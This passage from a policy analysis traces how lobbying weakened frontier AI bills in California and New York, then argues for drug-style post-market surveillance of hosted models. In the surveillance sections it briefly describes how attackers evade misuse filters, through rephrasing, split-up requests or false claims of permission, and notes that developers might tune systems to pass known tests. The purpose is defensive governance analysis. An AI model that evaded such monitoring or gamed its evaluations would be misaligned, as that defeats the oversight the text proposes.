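Developers had the staff to monitor their own models but had reasons not to want a legal duty to do so. Many lobbied against frontier AI bills, often in public letters that asked for specific changes. Comparing these letters with successive drafts of the bills shows which duties were removed and who had asked for their removal.

Lobbying could have produced the emphasis on pre-release documentation in two ways. Companies might have accepted duties before release but fought those that would apply for as long as they offered a model. In that case, the duties that disappeared from the drafts should mostly have been continuing ones. Or companies might have fought binding rules at every stage but tolerated documentation requirements, which added little work because companies already wrote most of the documents. The drafts fit the second account better.

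### What companies said against SB 1047

California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, while Anthropic and Elon Musk ended up cautiously supporting it. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported that every major AI company, including Anthropic, either lobbied against the bill directly or belonged to a trade group that did. Members don't always agree with their trade group, so a group's letter is weaker evidence of what a company wanted than a letter from the company itself.

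The objections covered every stage of a model's life, from before training to after release. In March, CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, led a coalition that objected to the shutdown requirement and called the rules on incident reporting vague and unreasonable. In June, BSA (2024), a software trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, objected to duties before training and before release, and to the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. It argued that a company often doesn't understand an incident within three days and would have to take people off fixing the problem to write the report. It also thought the definition of an incident was too broad, since a company might have to report a clerical error that briefly gave an employee access to a model's weights.

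Companies gave four main reasons for their opposition: cost, uncertainty, secrecy and conflicting state rules. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote that start-ups would have to hire expensive outside lawyers. Supporters replied that the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, but the firm said several start-ups it had funded had raised more than that.

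The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes a Meta executive who complained that the bill was "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist". The software trade group SIIA (2024) wanted California to wait until the National Institute of Standards and Technology had finished its own work. Other objections concerned secrecy. Andreessen Horowitz feared that competitors could obtain confidential audit material through a public-records request, and BSA warned that a yearly statement of how a safety protocol might fail could give attackers instructions.

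OpenAI (2024) relied mostly on the last reason. Its letter of 21 August argued that catastrophic risks were a national security matter that the federal government should handle, and that a "patchwork of state laws" would slow innovation. It didn't ask to change any particular duty. This argument would apply to a state law that required only monitoring or only release reports, so it can't explain why one kind of duty survived better than the other.

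Andreessen Horowitz came closest to arguing for a law centred on release. It wrote that regulation normally "comes into play when technology is deployed to consumers", and that American companies had succeeded partly because they could do research and development freely before then. The bill would have regulated developers even if they never sold a model. This is an argument against duties during training and internal use, but it gives no reason to reduce duties after release, so it doesn't explain why the laws require so little at that stage.

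### Anthropic's proposed exchange

On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) wrote that it would support the bill if legislators made a long list of changes. It most wanted to change what it called "pre-harm enforcement", the state's power to sue a company for inadequate precautions before anyone had been hurt. Anthropic thought the state might be wrong about which precautions worked. Its own safety policy was less than a year old, and the company had found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product launch.

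Anthropic proposed requiring developers to publish a safety protocol but letting them decide what went into it. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only if a developer failed to write, publish or follow its protocol, made false statements about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. If flaws in the protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model.

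Anthropic justified the added liability by arguing that a developer can train a model to refuse, so the developer should have to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps to prevent it. By contrast, Anthropic said, a court wouldn't blame a laptop manufacturer for a terrorist attack planned on one of its machines, because the manufacturer couldn't have prevented it.

This complicates the explanation that companies simply wanted fewer duties, because Anthropic was asking for less enforcement before harm and more accountability afterward. The threat of liability would also have given developers a reason to monitor released models for warning signs, since they might have to pay for a catastrophe.

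But the limits on enforcement before harm would also have covered continuing duties. Under Anthropic's proposal, for example, the state could not have required weekly reviews of a hosted model's logs. The proposal would have removed prescriptive rules both before and after release and relied on lawsuits instead. Anthropic also asked to loosen one continuing duty directly, by extending the deadline for incident reports from 72 hours to 15 days.

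### The amendments of summer 2024

Legislators weakened SB 1047 in several steps. The table lists the main cuts and the companies or groups that had objected to the earlier provisions. Legislators made most of the cuts in August, when the bill passed the Assembly Appropriations Committee, but they had already removed the ban on training in June.

| What legislators removed or weakened | When it applied | Who had objected | Another possible reason |
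|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on starting to train a model if an unreasonable risk remained | Before training | BSA | A developer can't judge the risk well before the model exists |
| Specific test plans, now due before release instead of before training | Before training | Anthropic | Developers revise their tests as they learn about a model |
| "Reasonable assurance" against critical harm, which became "reasonable care" | Training and release | Andreessen Horowitz | Courts already use reasonable care in negligence cases |
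| Civil penalties for violations that caused neither harm nor imminent danger | Every stage | Anthropic | Nobody had established which precautions worked |
| The Frontier Model Division, a specialist regulator | Every stage | Anthropic, BSA | Overhead for the state |
| Penalty of perjury for false yearly compliance statements | During use | Anthropic, BSA, Andreessen Horowitz | Existing law already covers false documents filed with public agencies |

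Only the last row concerns the period of use alone. The change to test plans moved documentation closer to release, but from before training rather than from after deployment. Nathan Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that testing is often iterative, so a developer may be unable to specify its tests before training.

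Another change removed a strong pre-release check. The version that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) analysed in June would have required developers, from 2028, to obtain a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before using or releasing a model. The final bill required a yearly audit but did not make release depend on it. Neither Anthropic nor BSA had asked for this change in their letters.

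The evidence that companies influenced the August amendments is strong. Anthropic requested changes in writing in July, and many matching changes followed within a month. Wiener told reporters that he had "addressed core concerns from industry leaders", as quoted in Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024). He had a reason to stress his concessions, because he still needed votes and the governor's signature, but his account fits the sequence of letters and drafts.

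Companies weren't the only critics. The open-source developers Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) asked Wiener to protect people who share software and models freely. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and several Californian members of Congress opposed the bill. Wiener may therefore have made some changes to satisfy researchers or fellow Democrats, even if companies also wanted them.

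Companies also did not get everything they wanted. By 21 August, Anthropic (2024) judged that the bill was about halfway between the original and its own proposal, and that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The bill kept the 72-hour deadline, the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, the shutdown requirement and the yearly audit. Legislators also added requirements that developers publish redacted safety protocols and audit reports, which they would previously have sent to the regulator, and that the state write binding rules for auditors. CCIA (2024), a trade group for computer and communications companies, and its allies still opposed the bill two days after Anthropic's second letter.

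### Newsom's veto

In his veto message of 29 September 2024, Newsom (2024) objected that California's SB 1047 selected models by their cost and computing power instead of their risks. He thought that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security.

Newsom's complaint that the bill ignored whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments" closely resembled one that BSA had made in June. BSA pointed out that the same model might support a hospital or suggest a recipe, uses that carry different risks. Newsom likewise objected to strict standards for "even the most basic functions". BSA may have influenced him, but he could easily have met the idea elsewhere, because the EU had been drafting its AI Act around the uses of AI systems since 2021. He certainly had the industry's importance in mind, as he began by noting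 that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

In his veto message, Newsom wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols and that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". He did not ask for a law about release documents, and he did not criticize the yearly audit, the compliance statement or the deadline for reporting incidents.

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after vetoing SB 1047, did not address his complaint that the earlier bill ignored how models are used. It still selects models by computing power, and its duties are the same whether people use a model in hospitals or for recipes. Perhaps the expert report he commissioned after the veto satisfied his demand for evidence, or perhaps the burden of SB 1047's duties mattered more to him than his veto message suggests. The second possibility would fit the lobbying explanation, but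 no public document confirms it.

### SB 53 and the concessions of 2025

Wiener's second bill, SB 53, started out narrower than SB 1047. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the controversial parts of SB 1047 that the final law left out, but most of these were already absent from SB 53 when the main negotiations began. After the veto of SB 1047, Wiener needed a bill that Newsom would sign, so he had reason to leave out what opponents had fought hardest. In a press release on the California State Senate website, his office presented the bill as putting companies' voluntary commitments into law.

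SB 53's 15-day deadline for incident reports shows how hard it is to prove lobbying influence. Anthropic had asked for a 15-day deadline in July 2024. A year later, SB 53 already contained one (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025), before the late round of concessions to opponents. Wiener may have taken the number from Anthropic, but the EU's rules for high-risk systems also allow up to 15 days for reporting most serious incidents, so the match alone doesn't show that he did.

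In July 2025, the committee made the bill stricter. It proposed yearly outside audits of whether developers followed their own protocols, starting in 2030 so that enough auditors would be available. It also proposed that developers disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control. By 5 September, the bill no longer included the audits, and developers' frameworks no longer had to cover the shutdown disclosure.

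In September, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) wrote that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The committee thus acknowledged that opponents influenced the text, though it didn't record who had asked for each change. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, both industry groups, opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet would oppose it unless legislators amended it further. Anthropic supported it.

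The next table compares duties in the July version, including the committee's amendments, with the September version.

| July 2025 | When it applied | September 2025 | A possible reason besides lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain any decision to release a model that would pose a catastrophic risk | Release | Summarize the risk assessments and their results | Few developers would describe their own model that way |
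| Report how much access outside testers had before release, and any limits on what they could disclose | Release | Report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved | Simpler reports |
| Publish assessments of risks from internal use | Internal use | Send confidential summaries to the state | Security |
| Describe procedures for monitoring critical safety incidents in models under the developer's control | During use | Describe the approach to "identifying and responding to" such incidents | Shorter wording that could still include monitoring |
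| Report unauthorized access to a model's weights | After an event | Report it only if it results in death or injury | Fewer trivial reports |
| Yearly outside audit from 2030 | Recurring | None | Too few qualified auditors |

The fourth row shows the clearest loss of a monitoring provision. The July text would have required a developer to tell the public how it planned to monitor, but without requiring any particular kind of monitoring, and to say whom it would notify of an incident and how quickly. Under the September text, a developer can describe its approach without mentioning monitoring procedures.

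Later changes also considerably weakened the requirements for release documents. The July text would have required a company that knowingly released a catastrophically risky model to publish its reasons and the limits of the tests behind its decision, which would have been much more informative than a summary of results. The loss of this provision would be odd if lobbyists had been trying to protect duties at release while cutting later ones.

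Opponents also won changes that affected every stage. Legislators reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted false statements made reasonably and in good faith. However, they broadened the definition of a catastrophe by lowering the threshold from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

A shortage of auditors is a weak explanation for dropping the audits, because the July version already gave the profession more than four years to grow. Illinois will require audits from 2028, two years earlier than California would have.

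SB 53 has much in common with what Anthropic proposed in 2024. Companies write their own protocols, and the state enforces publication, honesty and compliance. But the law omits the other half of the proposal, which tied a developer's liability for a catastrophe to the quality of its protocol. Anthropic had warned that transparency alone would allow companies to adopt very weak practices while facing "only the very soft incentive of public disapproval". SB 53 is somewhat stronger than that because it binds companies to their own promises.

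### The rewriting of the RAISE Act

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 still contained a ban on unreasonably risky releases. Governor Hochul then had until 1 January 2026 to sign it, veto it or negotiate "chapter amendments", changes that the legislature agrees to pass after she signs. After Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September, the Future of Privacy Forum said a central question in those negotiations was whether to align the New York bill more closely with California's law.

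Hochul signed the bill on 19 December. The agreed amendments dropped the ban, which was New York's strongest pre-release rule, and adopted most of California's text, but they kept New York's short 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. This is the opposite of what one would expect from a preference for pre-release duties.

The industry was putting pressure on New York politicians. In November 2025, while the bill was awaiting Hochul's decision, a political committee called Leading the Future announced a campaign against Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the Assembly, who was running for Congress. The committee's backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The campaign shows that the bill's opponents were willing to spend money against its sponsor, but it doesn't establish what persuaded Hochul.

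She had other possible reasons to copy California. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that differences between the two bills had raised concerns about conflicting requirements for companies that operate nationally. On 11 December, President Trump had also ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and a state might reasonably prefer to defend a text that another large state had already enacted. Companies had raised the concern about conflicting rules for years, so lobbying and a desire for uniformity could both have contributed to her decision.

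### The EU Code of Practice

The EU is a useful test of the lobbying explanation because the document companies were arguing over there included continuing duties. Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice between autumn 2024 and July 2025, publishing three drafts for comment before the final version. Companies objected especially to copyright commitments and outside testing, which they said went beyond the AI Act. In early July 2025, the chief executives of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in applying important parts of the Act. A pause would have delayed both documentation and continuing duties.

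The final code still committed signatories to monitor their most capable models after release. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed it. Google warned that departures from EU copyright law, slow approvals and the exposure of trade secrets could hold back AI in Europe. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

xAI signed only the safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. That chapter contains the commitments on post-market monitoring and incident reporting. xAI rejected the copyright chapter and the transparency chapter, which is mostly about documentation. If companies objected mainly to continuing duties, xAI would probably have made the opposite choice.

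This evidence has limits. The Act already requires providers of models with systemic risk to address risks from use, so refusing the safety chapter would not have freed xAI from that responsibility. Companies may also accept a commitment more readily in a voluntary code, where they can propose another way to comply, than in a statute with fixed penalties. But the dispute shows that several leading developers could accept monitoring after release.

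### Why documents survived

The drafts suggest that companies and their allies weakened binding duties wherever these appeared. In California, those duties included the ban on risky training runs, the specialist regulator and the audits. New York's draft lost its ban on risky releases. Publication requirements often survived, and legislators expanded them in August 2024.

Companies had less reason to fight publication. Anthropic wrote that transparency about safety practices had "very few downsides", and it had already found the burden of its own safety policy reasonable. Legislators could therefore settle on requiring companies to publish such policies, which safety advocates wanted and at least some developers would accept. Companies also already published system cards at release, but had no comparable habit of publishing regular reports on how people used their models. A compromise based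 on existing documents would centre on release even if no lobbyist had asked for that.

Lobbying also helps explain why SB 1047 lost its rules on conduct, which companies' own frameworks could not explain. The evidence is strongest for the August 2024 amendments and good for the 2025 ones. It is much weaker for the veto and the changes in New York, where it consists mainly of timing and similar arguments.

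Lobbying explains the lack of monitoring less well. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed SB 1047's duties in June 2024, before the August cuts, and none of them required a developer to check how people were using a released model. The July 2025 version of SB 53 required developers to describe how they would monitor incidents, but set no minimum. Companies can't have persuaded legislators to delete a duty that the bills didn't contain. Wiener may have left it out because he expected opposition, or because he and the bill's sponsors were thinking mainly about preventing a catastrophic release. The amendment histories don't show which, because they record only changes made after the first draft.

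## The case for lifecycle duties modelled on post-market surveillance

None of the California bills required a developer to check how people use a released model, but such duties are routine in medicine. Supporters of lifecycle duties want to adapt medicine's post-market surveillance to frontier AI. In medicine, this surveillance supplements the checks made before sale. According to *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved 110 new drugs and biologics between 2009 and 2012. At first approval, the agency attached at least one postmarketing requirement, an order to carry out further research, to 97 of them.

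### How surveillance works for medicines and devices

Drug trials before approval can miss rare side effects because they include too few people. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has about a 26 percent chance of including at least one case. Once two million people take the drug, it will harm about 200 of them.

Regulators learn about many of these cases from passive reports, in which a doctor or patient who suspects that a drug caused a reaction tells the regulator or the manufacturer. This system is inexpensive, but most reactions go unreported. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries and found a median under-reporting rate of 94 percent, according to the summary in *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms*. The middle half of the estimates ran from 82 to 98 percent. At those rates,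 60 reports of a reaction could represent about 330 cases or about 3,000. Even severe reactions often go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, of which only 4 percent reached the national monitoring programme.

In active surveillance, researchers look for cases themselves by following a group of patients or searching hospital and insurance records. Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues (2022), in *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*, used an active study to estimate under-reporting for a glaucoma medicine and a brand of artificial tears. They needed dose counts to compare passive reports with the active study's results, so they calculated passive reports per 10,000 daily doses sold and reactions per 10,000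 daily doses used in the active study.

Manufacturers also send regulators periodic safety reports, which bring together new cases, new research and estimates of how many people have taken the drug.

Analysts then search all this evidence for signals, which are patterns that might mean a drug is causing harm. One common method compares a drug's reports with those for other drugs. Suppose liver injury appears in 30 of 1,000 reports about a new drug (3 percent) and 500 of 100,000 reports about all other drugs (0.5 percent). It then appears six times as often in reports about the new drug. This comparison doesn't require a count of patients, but it can't show how common the injury is, and a newspaper story can distort it by prompting more reports. A signal is a reason to investigate. If the investigation confirms it, the regulator can require a new warning, restrict who receives the drug, or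 take it off the market.

Safety actions after approval are common. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved between 2011 and 2020 through accelerated approval, a pathway for promising treatments. The agency later took safety action on 36 of them (69 percent). It added warnings or precautions for 33 and boxed warnings, the most prominent kind, for six. Two drugs left the market for safety reasons. The median time from approval to the first action was 2.2 years. The share of drugs with safety actions is probably lower for drugs in general, because accelerated approval often rests on fewer and shorter trials. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* reports a share of about a third for treatments approved between 2001 and 2010.

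Makers of medical devices have similar duties to investigate complaints and correct faults, but surveillance of AI devices is much less developed. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li et al., 2025) cites a review in which only 9 percent of the AI health tools registered with the FDA had a post-deployment surveillance plan. Medicine therefore offers a well-tested method but little experience of applying it to AI.

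### Why models may need surveillance more than drugs do

A general-purpose model has no fixed use, whereas a drug is approved for a particular use and doctors sometimes prescribe it for a small range of others. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) argues that tests before release can't fully predict a model's effects, because these depend on how people and institutions use it.

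A drug's active ingredient also stays the same after approval, whereas people keep connecting a model to new tools and fine-tuning it (training it further for a particular task). *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that testers may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or worse tools than later users will.

People who misuse AI models also adapt, trying another request when one fails, whereas a drug's side effects don't change because a regulator has warned about them. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition in which participants found more than 60,000 successful attacks on recent models from seven developers. That total shows that many ways around the safeguards remained after release, though not how often attacks succeed or whether they would cause real harm.

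Post-market surveillance of drugs would need some changes to work for AI models. A patient who develops a rash usually knows which drug she has taken, but a hospital hit by a cyberattack may not know whether a model helped the attacker, so it can't report the model. Passive reports will be even less complete for misuse than they are for side effects, and developers will have to look for cases themselves.

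Evidence on who finds AI failures is limited. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) analysed 480 publicly recorded AI incidents from 2020 to 2026. Internal monitoring detected 24 of them, and outsiders such as journalists, users and regulators found the other 456. But problems that companies find and fix quietly rarely become public. The study also excluded malicious misuse, so it can't show how well developers detect attackers. Still, its findings suggest that a surveillance system should accept outside reports.

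Surveillance of models would also have to be faster. If the first warning about a model took 2.2 years, as it typically did for the cancer drugs, many people would already have moved on to a newer version.

### The data that Stein and colleagues want to connect

Stein and colleagues divide the evidence about released models into three kinds, which different organisations usually hold:

- **Model integration and usage:** which companies build on a model, in which industries and regions, and how heavily they use it. The company that hosts the model usually has this information.
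- **Application usage:** what people do with a particular product, such as a language-learning app or a tool for ranking job applicants. The company that makes the product usually has it.
- **Impacts and incidents:** what happens to people and society as a result. Researchers and governments can often observe this better than companies can, for example through surveys and incident reports.

The proposed monitoring is "interconnected" because each kind of data is hard to interpret alone. Suppose patients complain about wrong dosage advice from three health apps. The faults might look unrelated until usage data shows that all three apps run on the same model and that the complaints began the week its developer updated it. An investigator would then know which company to ask for a correction.

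OpenAI develops ChatGPT's models and runs the app, so it can see both how heavily people use the models and what they use them for. Mistral's Large model also runs on Microsoft's servers, where other companies build apps on it. Microsoft processes those requests and the app companies know what their products are for, but Mistral may see little of how heavily the model is used there or for what purposes. In such cases, a monitoring duty that applied only to the developer would miss much of the evidence. Article 72 of the EU AI Act partly addresses this by requiring the provider of a high-risk system to monitor it, but that provider may not be able to see what other companies are doing with the same model.

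Stein and colleagues want governments to start by requesting a few figures, such as total use, use by industry, and the numbers of refused requests and closed accounts. They warn that industry figures might reveal commercial secrets, that misuse figures might help attackers, and that a company that has to report misuse has a reason not to look hard for it.

Stein and colleagues make a case for monitoring but don't test it on AI. The evidence they cite from other industries is encouraging but mixed. Incident reporting in healthcare works best when it leads to standard corrective actions, and accident investigations sharply reduced transport deaths only in high-income countries. Who should do the monitoring is also unclear. Stein and colleagues want governments to lead it, while *AI Model Registries* (2024) warns that direct government monitoring may be difficult for now because no country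 has robust standards for it. Governments could instead require companies to monitor and report, which would use their existing systems but give officials less oversight.

### What researchers have not yet solved

Ziosi and colleagues reviewed the literature on each stage of managing AI risks, from planning to mitigation. For each unsolved problem, they judged whether experts lacked a scientific consensus, whether frontier AI fitted badly with established risk management, or whether organisations weren't following practices experts already agreed on. These distinctions help legislators because a law can make companies follow an agreed practice but can't settle a scientific question.

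They put the lack of incentives for thorough monitoring in the last group, along with incident reporting. Companies share little data, mostly voluntarily, and a legal duty could change that. They cite research showing that only a small fraction of reported AI incidents led to any visible response, so a law that requires reports should also specify what happens after one is filed. But they warn that a growing number of reports could overwhelm regulators.

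Other problems would remain even if a law required monitoring. Established risk management doesn't cover how to combine data on a model's customers, uses and effects on society, and it has no ready way to keep monitoring accurate as users and models change. For example, a filter that recognised most hacking requests in January may miss many by June because users have learned to phrase them differently. Experts also disagree about how to use tracing tools, such as hidden marks that identify which model produced a text, without invading people's privacy.

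The review doesn't propose solutions. Its list of problems is probably incomplete because it leaves out monitoring as a separate stage to keep its scope manageable. It supports requiring developers to monitor, but suggests that a law shouldn't require the same monitoring technique for many years.

### Whether anyone can tell which version is in use

Investigators can trace contaminated medicine to a factory using the batch number on the packet. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines whether outsiders can trace a hosted model in the same way. It defines a silent update as a change that materially affects how a system behaves for its users but that no public notice links to a named version and date. The developer might retrain the model, or change a safety filter, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, or the rules that decide which model answers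 which question.

Abraham and Bucknall scored nine developers that sell access to their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, on 29 questions about version names, records of changes and safety tests. They scored seven companies that host models on a shorter set of questions. One researcher scored the companies using public documents and ordinary customer access, and a co-author checked whether the evidence supported the scores. They also consulted archived web pages from up to a year earlier.

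The developers published a lot about safety, but outsiders could not connect it to the models they were using:

- All nine gave their models dated or otherwise versioned names.
- Seven published numerical safety results.
- Two flagged safety-relevant changes in their release notes.
- One, Anthropic, named the exact version it had tested in a form that customers could request, though some of its results came from other internal versions.
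- None gave outsiders a way to confirm that the version they were using was the one the developer had tested.

OpenAI scored highest overall, with 23 of 37 points, but its documents still had gaps. Its GPT-5 safety report gave results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but OpenAI didn't say in the report whether any of them came from "gpt-5-2025-08-07", a version customers could request. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months, so if a customer reported a problem with it without giving a date, an investigator might not know which model to examine.

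The study measured disclosure and did not assess whether silent updates are dangerous. Many may make models safer, and Abraham and Bucknall could not observe how often silent updates happen. Developers may also keep good internal records that a regulator could demand. Even so, the findings weaken the case for relying on transparency reports, because readers can't tell how long a report stays accurate. Better labelling also seems feasible. One hosting company, Replicate, identifies each version by a content hash, a code calculated from the version's contents that changes whenever they do.

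Abraham and Bucknall propose that the response to an update should depend on what changed. A large shift in a model's abilities or in what it refuses to do would trigger a full re-evaluation, while a smaller measurable drift in behaviour would require updated documentation. If the developer changed a component, such as a filter, it would have to disclose the change within a fixed period. Disclosure could help attackers if it explained exactly how a filter had changed, so some details might have to go only to the regulator. Abraham and Bucknall also warn that developers could tune their systems to do well on known tests while behaviour drifts in ways those tests don't measure.

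Lifecycle duties would also protect researchers who test models in good faith. Six of the nine developers had terms of service that restricted benchmarking or could discourage it. Drug surveillance would be much less credible if companies could forbid independent scientists from studying their products.

### One hosted model under surveillance for a year

An invented example shows how these pieces might fit together. A developer releases a hosted model in January, and people soon have 50 million conversations a week with it. The law requires the developer to follow a surveillance plan for two dangers, that the model will help people hack into others' computers and that it will help them make a dangerous pathogen.

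| What the developer logs | What triggers a review | Whom it tells | What it must change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations that a filter flags as possible hacking; staff read a random 2,000 each week | The model gave real help in at least 35 of the 2,000 | The regulator within 72 hours, and any affected app companies | Fix the problem within 30 days or switch off the feature involved |
| Conversations that a filter flags as possible pathogen work | One confirmed case of expert-level help | The regulator within 24 hours | Block similar requests the same day and retest before lifting the block |
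| Every change to the model, its instructions, filters or tools | A rise of at least 10 percentage points on a fixed hacking test | The regulator, before wide access to the changed version | Re-evaluate the model and update its transparency report |
| Complaints from users, researchers and app companies | Three similar complaints about one version | The regulator, in a quarterly summary | Search the logs for more cases and correct any fault |

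In the first month, the filter flags about 20,000 conversations a week as possible hacking. Many of these come from students and security professionals with good reasons to ask. Staff read 2,000 of them and find that the model gave real help to an apparent attacker in about 20. That suggests about 200 such conversations a week among all those flagged, or four per million conversations with the model.

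The trigger is 35 because the count will vary by chance even if nothing has changed. If the average is 20, the count will reach 35 in only about 0.15 percent of weeks, or roughly an 8 percent chance of a false alarm over a year. If the true rate doubles, the count will reach 35 in about four weeks out of five, so the developer will almost certainly notice within a month. If the average rises only to 30, the count will reach 35 in only about one week in five. A lower trigger would catch this smaller increase sooner but cause more false alarms.

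Dolin and colleagues recommend choosing thresholds for clinical AI with known error rates and deciding in advance how much deterioration is acceptable. They limit their argument to models that make predictions, such as diagnoses, and say that monitoring even these remains an unsolved problem. For a chatbot, reviewers may also disagree about whether an answer gave an attacker real help.

In April, more people use the model. Conversations rise to 75 million a week and flagged ones to 30,000. The estimated number of attackers getting help rises from 200 to 300, but staff still find about 20 in their sample of 2,000 flagged conversations. A regulator that saw only the increase to 300 might think the safeguards were failing. If it also knew the total number of conversations, it could see that the rate is still four per million, though it might reasonably worry that more attackers are getting help.

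The developer of a hosted model already has a count of total use and could send it to the regulator to set against reports of harm. For hosted models, this answers the objection to post-market surveillance of AI that nobody has such a count, although not having it is a serious problem for outsiders. The developer and the regulator would have to agree on what to count, because a single request to an AI agent can set off hours of work on other computers.

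In June, the developer adds a tool that lets the model run programs on outside servers, but doesn't retrain the model. Under SB 53, the developer's own framework would determine whether this required a new transparency report. Under the plan, the developer must log the change and rerun the hacking test. The model's success rate has risen from 12 to 27 percent, so the developer must re-evaluate the model before giving everyone the tool.

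In August, attackers begin using a new tactic, falsely claiming to be repairing their own systems. Staff find 41 cases in the weekly sample, most of them involving this tactic. The developer tells the regulator within 72 hours, warns the app companies whose products the attackers used, and trains the model to ask for better evidence of permission. Two weeks later, the count is back to 19. SB 53 would not require the developer to report any of this unless someone was hurt or the case met another of the law's narrow definitions.

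In the example, a cloud company that also offers the model has missed the fix and in October is still running the version from before August. Abraham and Bucknall found a real difference of this kind: Anthropic removed Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's cloud service listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. The developer in the example can't count misuse on the partner's servers or repair the model there by itself. The law would therefore have to give the partner its own duties to monitor, report and install fixes, or require the developer to put those duties in their contract.

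In December, the developer writes a yearly report, similar to a periodic safety report for a drug. It combines the weekly counts, total use, complaints, changes to the system and the results of each fix. Officials can use it to check whether the safeguards improved over the year. They can also compare the model with others if developers have agreed on what to count.

### Hidden attackers, privacy and cost

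The plan counts only the misuse that the filter flags. An attacker who splits a job into many harmless-looking questions may never appear in the sample. Reading random unflagged conversations would hardly help. If the filter misses four attackers per million conversations, staff who read 2,000 of these a week would find about one attacker every two and a half years.

Outside testers could provide a better check by planting disguised attacks. If they plant 100 and the filter flags 60, the developer can raise its estimate from 200 attacks a week to about 330. The true figure could be higher, because real attackers may hide better than the testers. But regular planted tests would show whether the filter was getting worse, and they would make it harder for a developer to improve its figures by making its filter less sensitive.

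Privacy is a stronger objection, because most of the people whose conversations staff read will have done nothing wrong. In the example, about 1,980 of the 2,000 conversations each week involve no successful misuse, and some will contain private information. Stein and colleagues note that companies already automate most of their misuse monitoring. They recommend letting very few employees see personal data, and making every effort to remove or conceal it in anything shared with governments. They also suggest that governments could request anonymised chat logs from users who consent, but attackers are unlikely to volunteer. Catching misuse therefore seems to require some loss of privacy, which is a reason to limit monitoring to a few severe dangers, with firm rules against using the conversations for anything else.

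The cost seems manageable for a large developer. At ten minutes per conversation, reading 2,000 a week would take about 333 hours, or the work of about nine full-time employees. Engineers, planted tests and repairs would add to the cost, and covering ten dangers instead of one could require about 90 readers. But the state laws' heavier duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

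Badly targeted surveillance can still waste money. *Analysis of Mandatory Post‐Marketing Surveillance Studies Supports Revised Regulatory Requirements in Korea* covers 24 studies that Korean rules required. Of the 22 that measured effectiveness, none found results significantly different from those of earlier trials, and some of the safety findings also added little. Frontier models change more than drugs do, so monitoring them should produce more new information. Still, the Korean experience supports reviewing each duty after a few years and dropping those that yield nothing useful.

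### Harms too severe to learn from

Medical surveillance relies partly on reports of injured patients, but waiting for injuries would be too late to prevent a pandemic. The plan is meant to avoid this delay by counting cases where a model gives dangerous help, before anyone has used that help, and by requiring action after a single confirmed case involving a pathogen. That could prevent a catastrophe if the attacker still needed several weeks and many more conversations. It would fail if one conversation was enough or if the filter missed the attacker.

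Existing incident rules make it harder to learn from warnings. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites Gomez and colleagues, who compared SB 53 and the EU AI Act and found no duty to report near misses and no way to combine related incidents that were individually too small to report. A drug regulator can notice 30 similar liver injuries even if none of them would cause alarm alone, but a state office that receives reports only of catastrophes and a few other extreme events cannot use them to detect a similar pattern among smaller AI incidents.

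Post-market surveillance can't replace pre-release testing for the worst harms. It can show where those tests went wrong and sometimes give a developer time to act. The amount of time depends on whether the developer still controls the model.

### Which steps fail for open-weight models

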